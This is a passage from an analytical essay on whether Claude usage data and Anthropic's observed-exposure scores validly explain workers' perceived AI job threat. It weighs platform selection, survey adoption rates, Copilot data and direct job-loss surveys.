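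*Who Counts as Exposed?* points out that low usage of Claude may also mean that people use a different AI system. A clinic might already use another company's software to authorize refills, a task that used to be a fifth of one employee's work. If she told Anthropic's interviewer that AI was taking over her role, she could be counted as worried but in an occupation with low exposure. Her answer would then weaken the correlation between worry and Claude usage, even though she was right about her job.

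## Whether Claude usage represents AI use across the workforce

Anthropic's usage data don't cover workers who never use AI or who use only another company's AI. A product's users can differ a lot from the workforce as a whole, a difference called platform selection. In May 2026, Yin and Ogut argued that platform selection distorts any exposure score derived from conversations with one company's AI, because the score mixes what AI can do in an occupation with how much people in that occupation use the company's product.

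### Claude conversations and US employment

Yin and Ogut measure platform selection with a ratio for each occupation:

ψ = share of the platform's conversations ÷ share of US employment

A ratio of 1 means that the share of the platform's conversations about an occupation's tasks equals the occupation's share of the workforce. The table gives shares that Yin and Ogut report for Claude in February 2026, with the resulting ratios in brackets. Consumer conversations take place in Anthropic's own apps, and enterprise conversations come through its API.

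| Occupational group | US employment | Consumer conversations | Enterprise conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% (9.5) | 51.7% (15.2) |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% (2.3) | 3.1% (0.5) |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 9.4% (0.8) | 17.6% (1.5) |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% (0.08) | 0.1% (0.01) |
| Transportation | 8.9% | 0.2% (0.02) | 0.2% (0.02) |

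In Yin and Ogut's model, the ratio carries over into the exposure score:

score = ψ × true exposure + task selection + noise

Task selection means that the Claude users in an occupation may do different tasks from their colleagues. Ignoring the other two terms, if AI could do 30% of the work in two occupations with ratios of 2 and 0.5, their scores would be 60% and 15%. Collecting more conversations wouldn't help, because they would come from the same mix of users.

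However, ψ counts conversations rather than people, so a high ratio can have other causes. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, the August 2026 paper by Bick and colleagues, gives a formula for the number of conversations about a task:

conversations = how common the task is × share of its workers who use AI for it × conversations per use

Computer occupations would have a ratio above 1 even on a platform with typical AI users, because a larger share of people in these occupations use AI. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, about 80% of people in the main computer occupations use AI at work, compared with 45% of all workers. If AI users in every occupation were equally likely to choose Claude and had the same number of conversations, computer occupations would account for roughly 6% of conversations (3.4% × 80 ÷ 45). The actual consumer share is five times that. The rest must come from programmers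 having more conversations each, people in other jobs writing code, and programmers preferring Claude to other products. Only the last is platform selection in the strict sense, and the conversation data can't separate the three.

### Swapping the source of the usage data

Yin and Ogut also tested how much the choice of platform affects employment studies that use exposure scores. They ran the same regression with ten versions of an exposure score: Anthropic's published score and two variants of it, three releases of consumer Claude data, two releases of enterprise data, and two versions of a score from Microsoft Copilot. The regression used US survey records from 2015 to 2024 to estimate how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. If exposure were a fixed feature of an occupation, all ten versions should have produced similar estimates.

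For each standard deviation of exposure, the estimated fall in employment was 0.12 percentage points with the first consumer release, from December 2024, and 0.22 points with the February 2026 release. Yin and Ogut report this difference as a factor of 1.9, which excludes the two versions they had adjusted to match the workforce. Across all ten versions, the largest estimate is 22 times the smallest.

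Some of the variation among the ten versions probably comes from differences other than their users. Five are plain shares of conversations with no rating of what AI can do, and Microsoft built its score by a different method. The versions also cover different sets of occupations, so the number of survey records ranged from 8.6 million to 12.3 million.

The comparison between consumer and enterprise Claude data is cleaner because Yin and Ogut built an Anthropic-style score from each using the same classifier and task ratings. In three successive releases, the consumer data showed a fall in employment of 0.08 to 0.10 points, and the enterprise data a rise of 0.02 to 0.06 points. They concluded that the results had opposite signs because the users were different.

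None of the enterprise estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero, however, and estimates based on plain conversation shares showed a fall in employment for both consumer and enterprise data. The signs also changed when Yin and Ogut left out the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021. The consumer estimates turned positive in all three releases, and the enterprise estimates turned negative in two. The test is therefore poor evidence about what AI has done to employment, but it shows that researchers could reach different conclusions by choosing a different set of Claude conversations.

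Yin and Ogut then tried to remove platform selection by dividing the scores by ψ. The estimate for Anthropic's published score shrank by 93%, from −0.139 to −0.010, while the Copilot estimate shrank by 42%, from −0.191 to −0.110. They had expected a smaller change for Copilot because the mix of occupations in its data is closer to that of the US workforce. However, leaving out the pandemic years brings Anthropic's estimate to −0.003 without any reweighting, which makes the 93% reduction less striking.

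### How the rebuilt score differs from Anthropic's own

In Yin and Ogut's formula, an occupation's score rises in proportion to its share of conversations, whereas Anthropic uses the number of conversations only for its coverage threshold. Dividing Anthropic's score by ψ can therefore correct for a proportional effect that the score doesn't contain. Suppose Claude covers 60% of the work in each of two occupations, one with a ψ of 10 and the other with a ψ of 1. Anthropic gives both a score of 60%, but dividing by ψ lowers the first to 6% and leaves the second at 60%.

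Statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries are among the most exposed occupations in the original ranking, but reweighting oddly puts customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers at the top. Yin and Ogut see this as exposure in the workforce rather than among Claude users. But cashiers may have risen mainly because there are many of them and few Claude conversations about their work. The 93% can't be read as the share of Anthropic's score due to platform selection.

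Workers' choice of AI product can still affect Anthropic's score, because a task counts only if it appears in enough Claude conversations. Suppose a task needs 100 conversations to count, and one in 20 Claude users in each of two occupations has a conversation about a typical task. An occupation with 10,000 Claude users produces 500 conversations, so the task counts. An occupation with 200 users produces only 10, so the task doesn't count, even though its Claude users rely on Claude just as much. Many of the occupations with a score of zero could be in this position. The problem is greatest for small occupations and those whose workers prefer other products, while it should have little effect on the scores of heavily represented occupations such as programming.

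### What workers say they use

Bick and colleagues avoided platform selection by sampling the whole workforce in the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. Each round had about 5,000 respondents, and four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026 included detailed questions about AI. The survey company recruits from a panel of volunteers, so the sample isn't random. The researchers set targets for age, education, income and other characteristics, then weighted the answers to match official statistics, including those on occupations.

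Respondents typed in their job title and chose a matching occupation. The survey then showed them the ten most important activities for that occupation in O*NET. They marked the ones they did in their job, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. This let Bick and colleagues calculate the share of people doing a task who use AI for it, which isn't possible with conversation data.

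Bick and colleagues describe AI adoption as "widespread but shallow". In a column about the paper, they write that most occupations have some workers who use AI, but only 40% have at least half of their workers using it. Occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in whether a worker uses AI at all.

The table compares adoption in the survey with observed exposure for the three occupations that Anthropic ranks highest.

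| Occupation | Observed exposure | Workers who use AI at work |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5% | 81.2% |
| Customer service representatives | 70.1% | 30.1% |
| Data entry keyers | 67.1% | 26.7% |

The columns don't have to match, because one measures a share of tasks and the other a share of workers. But programmers are near the top on both, while the other two occupations are well below average in the survey. Much of this difference could come from companies that build Claude into their software. If a company has Claude answer its customers, those conversations raise the score for customer service, but the remaining staff may truthfully say that they don't use AI. The survey can therefore miss the kind of automation that would worry them most.

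The survey can also miss AI use, because people may not notice AI built into ordinary software and the survey leaves out tasks outside an occupation's top ten. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their adoption rates as lower bounds.

### Why conversation data favor generic activities

Bick and colleagues compared their survey with data from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot by sorting AI use from each source into the same 332 activities. The ten most common activities accounted for 22% of AI use in the survey but 46% in the Claude data, 53% in the ChatGPT data and 61% in the Copilot data.

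They attribute much of this concentration to too many conversations being assigned to generic tasks. O*NET often describes a task by its purpose, while a conversation usually shows only the activity. In their example, an economics professor asks AI to help analyze data for a research project. In O*NET this belongs under "Research topics in area of expertise", but a classifier that doesn't know the user's job may choose an activity about analyzing data to find trends, which isn't on the list for economics professors.

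Designing computer systems and applications was the largest category in the Claude data, at 16.7% of use, but made up only 2.0% of AI use in the survey. It accounted for 61% of the total disagreement between the two sources, measured by squared differences. The sources matched more closely on the order of activities (rank correlation 0.57) than on their exact shares (correlation 0.34). That is somewhat reassuring for observed exposure, which depends little on exact shares once a task has passed the threshold.

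### How Copilot's users differ from Claude's

Data from Microsoft give another view of platform selection. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analyzed 200,000 US conversations with the free Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024 and found considerably less computer and mathematical work than in Claude conversations. In the comparison by Bick and colleagues, gathering information made up 23.2% of Copilot use and 0.7% of Claude use, while designing computer systems made up just 0.1% of Copilot use. Copilot was part of a search engine, so people probably came to it with different needs.

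Tomlinson and colleagues calculated an AI applicability score for each occupation. Like Anthropic, they counted only activities that were common enough in the conversations; their threshold was 0.05% of use. They weighted each activity by how often Copilot completed it and how often it could help with at least a moderate part of it. They scored what users wanted to get done separately from what the AI did, then averaged the two scores. They didn't know the users' occupations, so they matched conversations to general activities and applied each activity to every occupation that includes it. Helping one person with a program therefore counts for both data scientists and web developers.

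Some broad occupational groups rank in the same order in the Copilot scores and Anthropic's observed exposure, despite the different users and methods. Yin and Ogut's averages of the Copilot scores are 0.295 for computer occupations and 0.208 for education occupations. Anthropic's observed exposure is also higher for computer occupations, by a wider ratio of roughly two to one. Sales is almost level with computer occupations in the Copilot data (0.292) but clearly behind them in Anthropic's. The contrast between software engineers and teachers is therefore probably not specific to Claude's users, while the positions of occupations between them depend more on which product supplies the data.

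### The case for usage data

Yin and Ogut think researchers should keep using conversation data. A company can analyze far more conversations than any survey has respondents, and can repeat the analysis every few months. Anthropic published five releases between December 2024 and February 2026. In Yin and Ogut's analysis, the survey by Bick and colleagues provided usable adoption rates for only 270 detailed occupations, while Anthropic's score covered more than 750.

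Frequent releases can also capture changes that a fixed rating would miss, although it can be hard to tell whether the work or the users have changed. Yin and Ogut ranked occupations by their share of consumer conversations in August and November 2025, the two periods that supplied data for observed exposure, and found that 27.5% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Anthropic's threshold should make its own ranking steadier, but the April report's comparison of the top and bottom quarters would still depend somewhat on when Anthropic collected the data.

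The other advantage is that conversations record what people did with AI, while theoretical exposure depends on raters' guesses about what a model could do. Those guesses can be far off. Based on one version of the 2023 ratings, Bick and colleagues would have expected 54% of receptionists to use AI at work, but only 7.6% did. Conversations also include uses of AI that no expert predicted.

One company's records of real use aren't necessarily a better guide to AI use in general than theoretical ratings are. Across detailed occupations, Yin and Ogut found no correlation above 0.41 between platform data and the share of surveyed workers who said they use AI. Bick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between adoption and β, the rating behind Anthropic's theoretical exposure. The two analyses used different survey data and occupational categories, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.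 Still, they suggest that β may predict which workers use AI at least as well as one company's conversations do. Conversation data are more convincing as evidence of what people do with a particular product.

### When respondents and scores come from the same users

The April report drew both its respondents and the conversations behind its exposure scores from Claude's users. This is partly an advantage for studying the respondents themselves. A programmer who uses Claude has seen what it can do, so Claude's usage data may describe the tool that worries her better than an average across all AI products would.

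The two groups still aren't identical. The scores include API use by companies whose employees may have no personal account. The respondents lived all over the world, while the task lists describe occupations in the United States.

The finding extends to all workers only if Claude users are about as worried as other people in their occupation. This is more doubtful in occupations where few people use AI. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 78.8% of software developers used AI at work, compared with 10.4% of licensed practical nurses, so a nurse who uses Claude may be less typical of her occupation than a developer who does. However, these figures cover only use at work, and the nurse may use Claude only at home.

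A made-up example shows how this could change the link between exposure and worry. Suppose 80% of programmers and 10% of nurses use AI, and 15% of the programmers who use it and 5% of the nurses who use it feel that their job is under threat. A survey of users would find a gap of 10 points. If non-users are 3 points less likely to feel threatened than users in the same occupation, the gap between all programmers and all nurses is 12.1 points. If they are 3 points more likely, it is 7.9 points. The survey of users could therefore understate or overstate the link in the workforce, depending on how threatened non-users feel.

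Workers threatened by another company's AI, like the clinic employee in the earlier example, weaken the measured correlation, but drawing both measures from Claude users could also strengthen it. Suppose the paralegals who use Claude are unusually keen on it. They try it on more of their tasks, so more tasks pass the threshold and the exposure score for paralegals rises. Having seen Claude do so much of their work, they may also be more likely to tell the interviewer that it threatens their job. Paralegals would then show both high exposure and high worry, even if most paralegals rarely used AI and felt secure. A large number of Claude users in an occupation wouldn't produce this effect by itself, because the April report uses the share of respondents who feel threatened, not the number. The users would have to differ from their colleagues in both how they use Claude and how they feel about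 it.

Anthropic could test for this by keeping its figures on perceived job threat and replacing observed exposure with the adoption rates from Bick and colleagues or the scores from Tomlinson and colleagues. Massenkoff and McCrory note that their method can also incorporate usage data from other sources. If perceived job threat still rose with exposure, Claude's mix of users would be unlikely to explain the link. The test would not measure the worries of people who don't use Claude, which only a survey of the wider workforce can do.

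## What the correlation says about occupations and about individuals

Each point on the April chart shows one occupation's observed exposure and its rate of perceived job threat. Anthropic reports that a straight line through these points rises 1.3 percentage points for every 10 points of exposure.

All software developers have the same exposure score, whether they use Claude all day or once a month, so the chart can't show whether developers who use Claude more also worry more. In the text beside the chart, however, Anthropic describes the result as if each person had their own score, writing that a respondent was more concerned when the exposure measure "for that respondent was higher".

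### Reading the chart

The web version of the report contrasts software engineers, who worry more, with elementary school teachers, but doesn't give the rate for either. The newsletter Ninzaverse, whose author went through the charts, adds web developers to the worried occupations and clergy to the unworried ones. Neither the report's text nor the caption gives the number of respondents per occupation, a confidence interval for the slope, or a measure of how closely the points follow the line. Anthropic does show 95% confidence intervals for its productivity ratings.

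The number of respondents matters because few people mention a threat. In an occupation with 100 respondents and a true rate of 6%, chance could easily put the measured rate anywhere from 2% to 11%. With 2,000 respondents, the range narrows to about 5% to 7%. Clergy are probably a small group among Claude users. If 50 responded and their true rate was 4%, there would be a 13% chance that none mentioned a threat.

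Chance is a much smaller problem for the line as a whole. If Anthropic could match 20,000 respondents with a score, 6% of them mentioned a threat, and their exposure had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for the slope would run roughly from 1.1 to 1.5. The real interval is probably wider, because occupations also differ in worry for reasons unrelated to exposure, but chance is still unlikely to explain the slope.

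The caption describes the line as "a simple linear fit", without specifying whether large occupations count more than small ones. If they all count equally, 50 members of the clergy influence the line as much as several thousand developers. Such choices affected the results in Yu's study of how AI exposure relates to how dull, dirty and dangerous occupations are. Giving more weight to occupations with more workers weakened the link from −0.350 to −0.285. Comparing occupations only with others in the same broad group weakened it more, from −0.674 to −0.350.

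The April slope could shrink in the same way if much of it comes from the difference between computing and other occupations. A cut as large as Yu's would take it from 1.3 to about 0.7. Anthropic reports that its finding of large productivity gains in high-paying jobs holds when computer and mathematical occupations are excluded. The web version doesn't mention the same check for perceived job threat, or any adjustment for age or country.

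The threefold ratio between the top and bottom quarters is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't specify whether these are quarters of the occupations or of the respondents. *Which jobs are most exposed to AI?*, an unofficial website that displays Anthropic's scores, counts 411 of 756 occupations with a score of zero, somewhat more than Meng and Chen's 379. If Anthropic divided the occupations, the bottom quarter could be an arbitrary selection from those tied at zero. If it divided the respondents, people in computing might fill much of the top quarter, since they made up roughly 30% of respondents in Anthropic's June survey results. The ratio would then nearly be a comparison between programmers and people in hands-on jobs.

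### How large the effect is

The slope and the ratio are easier to judge together. Suppose two groups differ by 50 points of exposure, and the more exposed group mentions a threat to their jobs three times as often. The slope predicts a gap of 6.5 percentage points between the two rates. Since one rate is three times the other, the gap is twice the lower rate, so the rates are 3.25% and 9.75%. More than 90% of the more exposed group would therefore never mention a threat to their jobs.

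The table repeats the calculation for smaller differences in exposure. The 17.6 points in the first row are the difference between the average scores for computing and education.

| Difference in exposure | Predicted gap in perceived job threat | Lower rate, if the ratio is three | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.6 points | 2.3 points | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 30 points | 3.9 points | 1.95% | 5.85% |
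| 50 points | 6.5 points | 3.25% | 9.75% |

A difference of 50 points is extreme, since the average score across the 756 occupations is 7.7% and only 35 of them reach 40%. Anthropic's chart by career stage suggests single-digit rates are realistic. Ninzaverse puts perceived job threat at around 8% for early-career respondents and 4% for senior ones.

Even in the 50-point example, someone's group is a poor guide to whether they mention a threat. If the groups are the same size, membership accounts for less than 2% of the variation in who mentions one. Anyone who assumed that a member of the exposed group felt threatened would be wrong about nine times out of ten. Points on a chart of occupations could still lie almost exactly on a line, because averaging removes the differences between colleagues.

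### Why the pattern can reverse within an occupation

The link between usage and worry could even be reversed among people who do the same job. The table shows an invented survey of 1,000 engineers and 1,000 teachers, and how many in each group say that AI threatens their job.

| | Heavy Claude users | Light Claude users | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 64 of 800 (8%) | 26 of 200 (13%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) |
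| Teachers | 2 of 200 (1%) | 28 of 800 (3.5%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Both | 66 of 1,000 (6.6%) | 54 of 1,000 (5.4%) | 120 of 2,000 (6%) |

Engineers use Claude more than teachers do and are three times as worried about losing jobs to AI, which is the pattern in the April report. Within each occupation, though, heavy users are less worried than light users. Pooling all 2,000 people hides this because most heavy users are engineers, who worry more whatever their usage. Perhaps people who rarely use AI fear that colleagues who do will overtake them.

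Some evidence suggests that heavy use and optimism go together. For the June report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people with a sample of each person's Claude sessions. People who handed whole tasks to Claude more often were more likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on their job security over the next year. They were also more optimistic about pay, finding a new job, meaning, autonomy and human interaction. Enthusiasm for AI could explain both the delegating and the optimism. Anthropic can't rule this out, although the estimates barely changed when it accounted for how long people had used Claude.ai.

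This result is consistent with the April chart, because an occupation's observed exposure depends mostly on which tasks people bring to Claude, while the June comparison concerns how completely each person delegates. But the result makes it risky to infer from the chart that the heaviest users are the most afraid, as Ninzaverse does when it writes that the people most worried about AI are "the people using AI the most".

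### Whether noticing AI at work causes the worry

Anthropic's conclusion that people's intuitions "track the usage data" requires three things to be true:

1. People in more exposed occupations mention a threat to their job more often.
2. They notice how much of their work AI is doing.
3. Noticing it makes them worry.

The April chart directly shows only that people in exposed occupations mention a threat more often. The June survey gives reasonable support to the idea that they notice what AI is doing, because people in occupations with higher observed exposure said that AI could do a larger share of their own tasks. But the survey asked what AI could do on its own, and people can judge that from a demonstration or a news story. The share they reported also rose with theoretical exposure, so it may reflect the nature of the job more than anything they had seen AI do in it.

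The evidence that noticing leads to worry is mixed. In the December interviews, perceived threat generally rose with the speedup people described, and according to Ninzaverse it was highest among those whose work had become much faster, which fits the explanation well. But the artists and writers whom AI had slowed down also felt threatened, even though AI was doing little of their work.

The June respondents who delegated most fit this explanation even less well. They gave higher estimates than other users of the share of their tasks that AI could do, yet were more optimistic about their job security. Surveys not limited to Claude users partly support the explanation. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that US workers who expect AI to do more of their own work also anticipate higher unemployment, and *What is Work For?* (2026) found that Indian workers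 who use AI at work are more likely to see their own job as open to automation. People probably have some sense of how much AI can do in their job, but whether it frightens them seems to depend on what they expect to happen next.

### Engineers and teachers

Software engineers use Claude for a lot of their work and worry more about losing their jobs to AI than elementary school teachers do. The explanation predicts this difference, but almost any other explanation would predict it too.

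One reason is that elementary school teachers have to be physically present. Theoretical exposure, which doesn't depend on data about Claude usage, reflects this. According to Euronews, it averages 94.3% in computer and mathematical occupations and 61.7% in education and library occupations. Even without having used AI, a teacher can work out that a school will still need an adult in the room, and an engineer can work out that her job consists of producing text on a computer.

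News about layoffs at technology companies would also worry engineers more than teachers. The best evidence for this is a remark by the engineer whom Anthropic quotes at the start of its section on worry, who was concerned "like anyone who has a white collar job these days". The engineer describes a danger to office work generally and doesn't mention any task that AI has taken over. *What is Work For?* reports a similar divide in its survey, in which 40% of white-collar workers and 29% of manual and service workers saw a high threat of AI replacing them. But news can't be the whole explanation if people who read the same headlines worry more when AI has sped up their own work.

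Differences in career stage could account for part of the gap if the engineers in the sample were younger. Ninzaverse's figures are 8% for early-career workers and 4% for veterans. If 60% of the engineers and 40% of the teachers were early in their careers, career stage alone would produce rates of 6.4% and 5.6%, a gap of 0.8 points. Even if every engineer were early-career and every teacher a veteran, engineers would mention a threat only twice as often, so career stage can't explain a ratio of three by itself. Age may even work in the other direction in the US workforce, where Massenkoff and McCrory found that workers in the most exposed occupations are older than those in occupations with no exposure, although Claude's users may have a different age pattern.

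Adjusting for career stage could also remove part of a real effect. In the June survey, people in their first year of work estimated that AI could do a larger share of their tasks than people with at least 15 years of experience did, by about 10 points. If junior engineers worry more because AI can do more of their work, career stage is one of the ways exposure leads to worry.

The direction of any bias from country is harder to predict. People in richer regions raised jobs and the economy more often in the December interviews, but people in lower-income countries were more concerned about losing their jobs in the June survey. The bias therefore depends on where the engineers and teachers lived and on which kind of worry is measured. Comparing engineers and teachers within one country would largely remove it.

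Engineers may also be more willing to talk about AI. Anthropic's general report in March gives some reason to doubt that this explains much, because Anthropic found that worry about displacement in general was spread fairly evenly across job categories. If engineers simply had more to say about AI and employment, they should have raised that worry more often too. They could still be more inclined than teachers to bring up their own jobs, especially if the interview began with a question about code.

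The teachers in the sample might also be unusual, since those who have a Claude account and accept an invitation to discuss AI could be more confident about it than their colleagues. The interviews would then understate how worried teachers are. But the bias would have to be large to erase the difference between teachers and engineers. For example, if 9% of engineers and 3% of the sampled teachers feel threatened, and the sample represents a third of all teachers, then 12% of the other two thirds would have to feel threatened for teachers to match engineers.

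Of these alternatives, only people's general knowledge of what each job involves looks strong enough to produce the whole difference between engineers and teachers. It is hard to rule out because it predicts the same order as Claude usage does. Several smaller effects could add to it, and mistakes in inferring who was an engineer or a teacher could distort the comparison further.

### Occupations that could separate the explanations

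Other occupations would make better tests, because their observed and theoretical exposure diverge. The table's averages for broad groups come from Euronews, except for the observed exposure of architecture and engineering, which comes from Dezeen's *Architects and engineers among professions most automatable by AI according to Anthropic*. The architecture and engineering group covers fields such as civil and mechanical engineering, while software engineers belong to the computer group.

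| Occupational group | Theoretical exposure | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 94.3% | 35.8% |
| Office and administrative | 90% | 34.3% |
| Legal | 89% | 20.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 84.8% | Close to zero |
| Arts and media | 83.7% | 19.2% |
| Education and library | 61.7% | 18.2% |

Observed exposure differs by only 2.2 points between legal and education occupations, so the April slope predicts a difference of 0.3 points in perceived job threat. Theoretical exposure is 27 points higher for legal occupations, so if people judge the threat by what AI could do in their job, legal workers should be clearly more worried than education workers.

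Dezeen cites a survey by the American Institute of Architects in which only 6% of practicing architects regularly used AI. If worry comes from seeing AI do the work, architects should be among the least worried professionals. If they are nearly as worried as software engineers, their worry must have another cause. Low worry among architects would be weaker evidence for the exposure explanation, because they might feel protected by licensing rules.

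Comparing office workers with computer workers could help test how news about technology companies affects worry. The two groups have almost the same average scores on both measures, so a large difference in worry would have to come from something the scores don't measure. Layoff news or readiness to talk about AI could explain it. So could the amount of use, because Anthropic's score is largely unaffected by how many conversations a task generates once it has passed the threshold. Adhikari (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence & Labor*, compared seven exposure measures with Claude usage and found that people in computing roles use Claude more than their exposure would suggest, while people in office and administrative roles use it less.

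Customer service representatives could show whether worry depends on who is using the AI. Their observed exposure is high partly because of their employers' systems, and fewer than a third of them use AI at work themselves. If worry depends on personal experience with AI, they should be much less worried than you would expect from their exposure score. If they are as worried as programmers, it may be because they have noticed their employers' systems taking over customers' questions.

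Creative workers seem to be an exception to the idea that worry rises with Claude usage. When Anthropic tested its interviewer on 1,250 professionals, the displacement of artists was one of the few topics with a pessimistic outlook. Arts and media occupations have roughly the same observed exposure as education, so a much higher rate of worry would put them well above the fitted line. Some of that gap could arise because the exposure score only covers Claude usage, while artists may be thinking of image generators made by other companies.

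The reverse case, an occupation with high observed but very low theoretical exposure, hardly exists, because Anthropic gives no credit for tasks that the 2023 raters thought a language model couldn't speed up. The two measures therefore tend to rise together, and a chart of worry against either one is likely to slope upward. Anthropic could separate them by including both in the same equation:

share mentioning a threat = a + b × observed exposure + c × theoretical exposure

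Claude usage would help to predict worry beyond what the nature of the job predicts if b stayed close to 0.13, the value that corresponds to the April slope, but not if b fell to around zero. In a simpler comparison, Massenkoff and McCrory found that official US forecasts of job growth were slightly lower for occupations with higher observed exposure, but had no such correlation with theoretical exposure. Worry might follow the same pattern, but that needs a separate test.

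Comparing people within a single occupation would give the most direct evidence on whether noticing AI causes worry. Software engineers who use Claude a lot and those who use it a little have the same exposure score, do similar work and read much the same news. Anthropic already has suitable data from its linked survey, in which roughly 2,900 of the 9,700 people work in computer and mathematical occupations. If about 10% of them expected to lose their job, comparing heavier and lighter users could detect a difference of a little over 2 percentage points.

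## What other surveys found by asking workers directly

The December interviewer never asked people whether they expected to lose their jobs, and Anthropic ended the April report by calling for structured surveys on such topics. Researchers have since published results from four surveys with direct questions about job loss, two of them run by Anthropic.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 US workers in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. Bracha, Hagler and Tang (2026) questioned a national panel of US household heads in December 2024 and again a year later for *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study. Anthropic (2026) polled the American public through YouGov for its Public Record. Anthropic also surveyed Claude users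 for its Economic Index Survey and published the first findings in June 2026.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Public Record | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, November and December 2025 | How worried they were about AI causing job loss, one of 20 possible harms | 64% at least "somewhat worried" |
| Bracha and colleagues | Workers in a panel of about 1,300 household heads, December 2025 | Agreement from 1 to 5 with "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI" | Just over 10% chose 4 or 5 |
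| Anthropic, Economic Index Survey | About 9,700 Claude users, spring 2026 | How likely they were to lose a job they wanted to keep within a year, for any reason | 10% "likely" or "very likely" |
| Hartley and colleagues | US workers who had heard of generative AI | The probability, from 0 to 100%, of losing their job to generative AI within two years | 20% on average |

### Why the figures differ so much

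The 64% is the highest figure because it covers job loss in general and because Anthropic counted anyone who chose 2 or more on a five-point scale of worry. Bracha and colleagues counted only those who chose 4 or 5.

People are also much more pessimistic about other people's jobs than about their own, so polls about jobs in general are a poor guide to how many people feel personally threatened. In the survey by Bracha and colleagues, 60% of workers expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry, six times the share who worried about their own job. More than a third of the Claude users thought there was over a 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within a year. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a national poll from April 2025, found that Americans expected AI to cause job losses but workers didn't expect their own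 jobs to disappear. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an October 2026 poll of over 7,300 adults, in which people expected AI to help the economy grow but not to add jobs.

The 20% in the survey by Hartley and colleagues is the average chance workers gave of losing their job, not the share who expect to lose it. Most people gave low numbers, and a minority gave very high ones. Workers who use AI on the job put the chance at 25% on average, but only 10% of them put it above 50%. That 10% is about the same as the share of workers in the Boston Fed study who worried about losing their job.

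Of the 10% of Claude users who thought they would probably lose their job, whatever the reason, 38% attributed it to AI when Anthropic asked why. That is about 4% of all respondents. The rates of perceived job threat that Ninzaverse took from the April charts are also in single digits.

One person can fit all four results. Suppose an accountant sees a 15% chance of losing her job to AI within two years. She may well be somewhat worried about job loss in general, which would put her in the 64%. She would probably choose 2 on the Boston Fed scale and "unlikely" in the Economic Index Survey, which would leave her out of both groups of 10%. Her 15% would slightly lower the average in the survey by Hartley and colleagues.

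In the Boston Fed study, the share of workers worried about their own job was 5% in December 2024, half the share in December 2025. The later figure is the closest counterpart to Anthropic's measure of perceived job threat, because Anthropic conducted its interviews that month.

The percentages people give for their own risk may be too high. Hartley and colleagues compare their survey's figures with a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, in which workers saw a 13% chance of losing their job within a year for any reason. Over two years, that would be a 24% chance (1 − 0.87²). A 20% risk from AI would make up most of that total, leaving little for ordinary layoffs, company closures and dismissals. Expectations may have risen since 2024, but people probably also overstate a risk when a survey asks about it by name. Comparisons between groups who answered the same question are more reliable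 than the percentages themselves.

### Do people in more exposed occupations worry more?

Hartley and colleagues divided workers into two groups by their occupation's theoretical exposure to AI, using the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The more exposed workers saw a 21% chance of losing their job to AI within two years, compared with 16% among the less exposed workers.

This is the best independent support for the April finding. Respondents chose their occupation from a list, so nobody had to guess it from their chatbot use. The question was direct, so the result doesn't depend on who brought up the subject. Claude users were at most a small part of the sample, and the exposure score contains no Claude data.

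The gap can be consistent with the larger, threefold difference in the April report, because an average probability can rise modestly while the share of very worried people triples. In a made-up example, 3% of the less exposed workers see an 80% chance of losing their job and the rest see a 14% chance on average, for an overall average of 16%. Among the more exposed workers, 9% see an 80% chance and the rest see a 15.2% chance on average, for an overall average of 21%. If only the very worried people mentioned a threat in an open interview, the more exposed group would mention it three times as often.

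Because the groups are based on theoretical exposure, the comparison doesn't show whether workers respond to the AI use they see around them or to the nature of their job. Workers' own use of AI probably explains some of the gap, because people who use AI at work gave an average of 25% and those who don't gave 18%. If half of the more exposed workers and a quarter of the less exposed ones used AI at work, this 7-point difference would account for 1.75 points of the 5-point gap.

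The sample behind the comparison is also somewhat unclear. Hartley and colleagues left the question out of the first wave, asked only AI users in the next four, and asked all workers only in March 2026. They don't specify which waves the 21% and 16% come from. Both figures are well below the AI users' average of 25%, so the comparison must include many people who don't use AI.

Their appendix gives averages for some occupations, though only for people who use AI at work. It lists the occupations that most often use AI for writing, programming or speaking, so many others are missing, including elementary school teachers.

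| Occupation | Average perceived chance of losing the job to AI | Respondents in the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 33.7% | 23 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 27.7% | 26 |
| Software and web developers and programmers | 26.4% | 228 |
| Lawyers and judicial law clerks | 10.9% | 69 |
| University and college teachers of health subjects | 4.1% | 17 |

Software developers are barely above the 25% average for all AI users, although their field has some of the highest scores on both exposure measures. So their worry in the April report may be less unusual than the contrast with elementary school teachers suggests. Developers could still raise the average for the whole workforce, because more of them use AI.

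Secretaries are about as worried as developers, as you would expect given that office and computer occupations have similar average exposure scores. There is no sign here that news about technology companies makes developers especially anxious. Lawyers who use AI are much less worried than the average user, despite their high theoretical exposure, which is evidence against the idea that people judge the threat by what AI could do in their job. Their answers fit their lower observed exposure better, though they may also feel protected by licensing rules.

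Except for the developers, these groups are too small to support firm conclusions. If individual answers typically vary by about 30 points, an average based on 26 secretaries could easily be off by 10 points, and not all of the 26 used AI.

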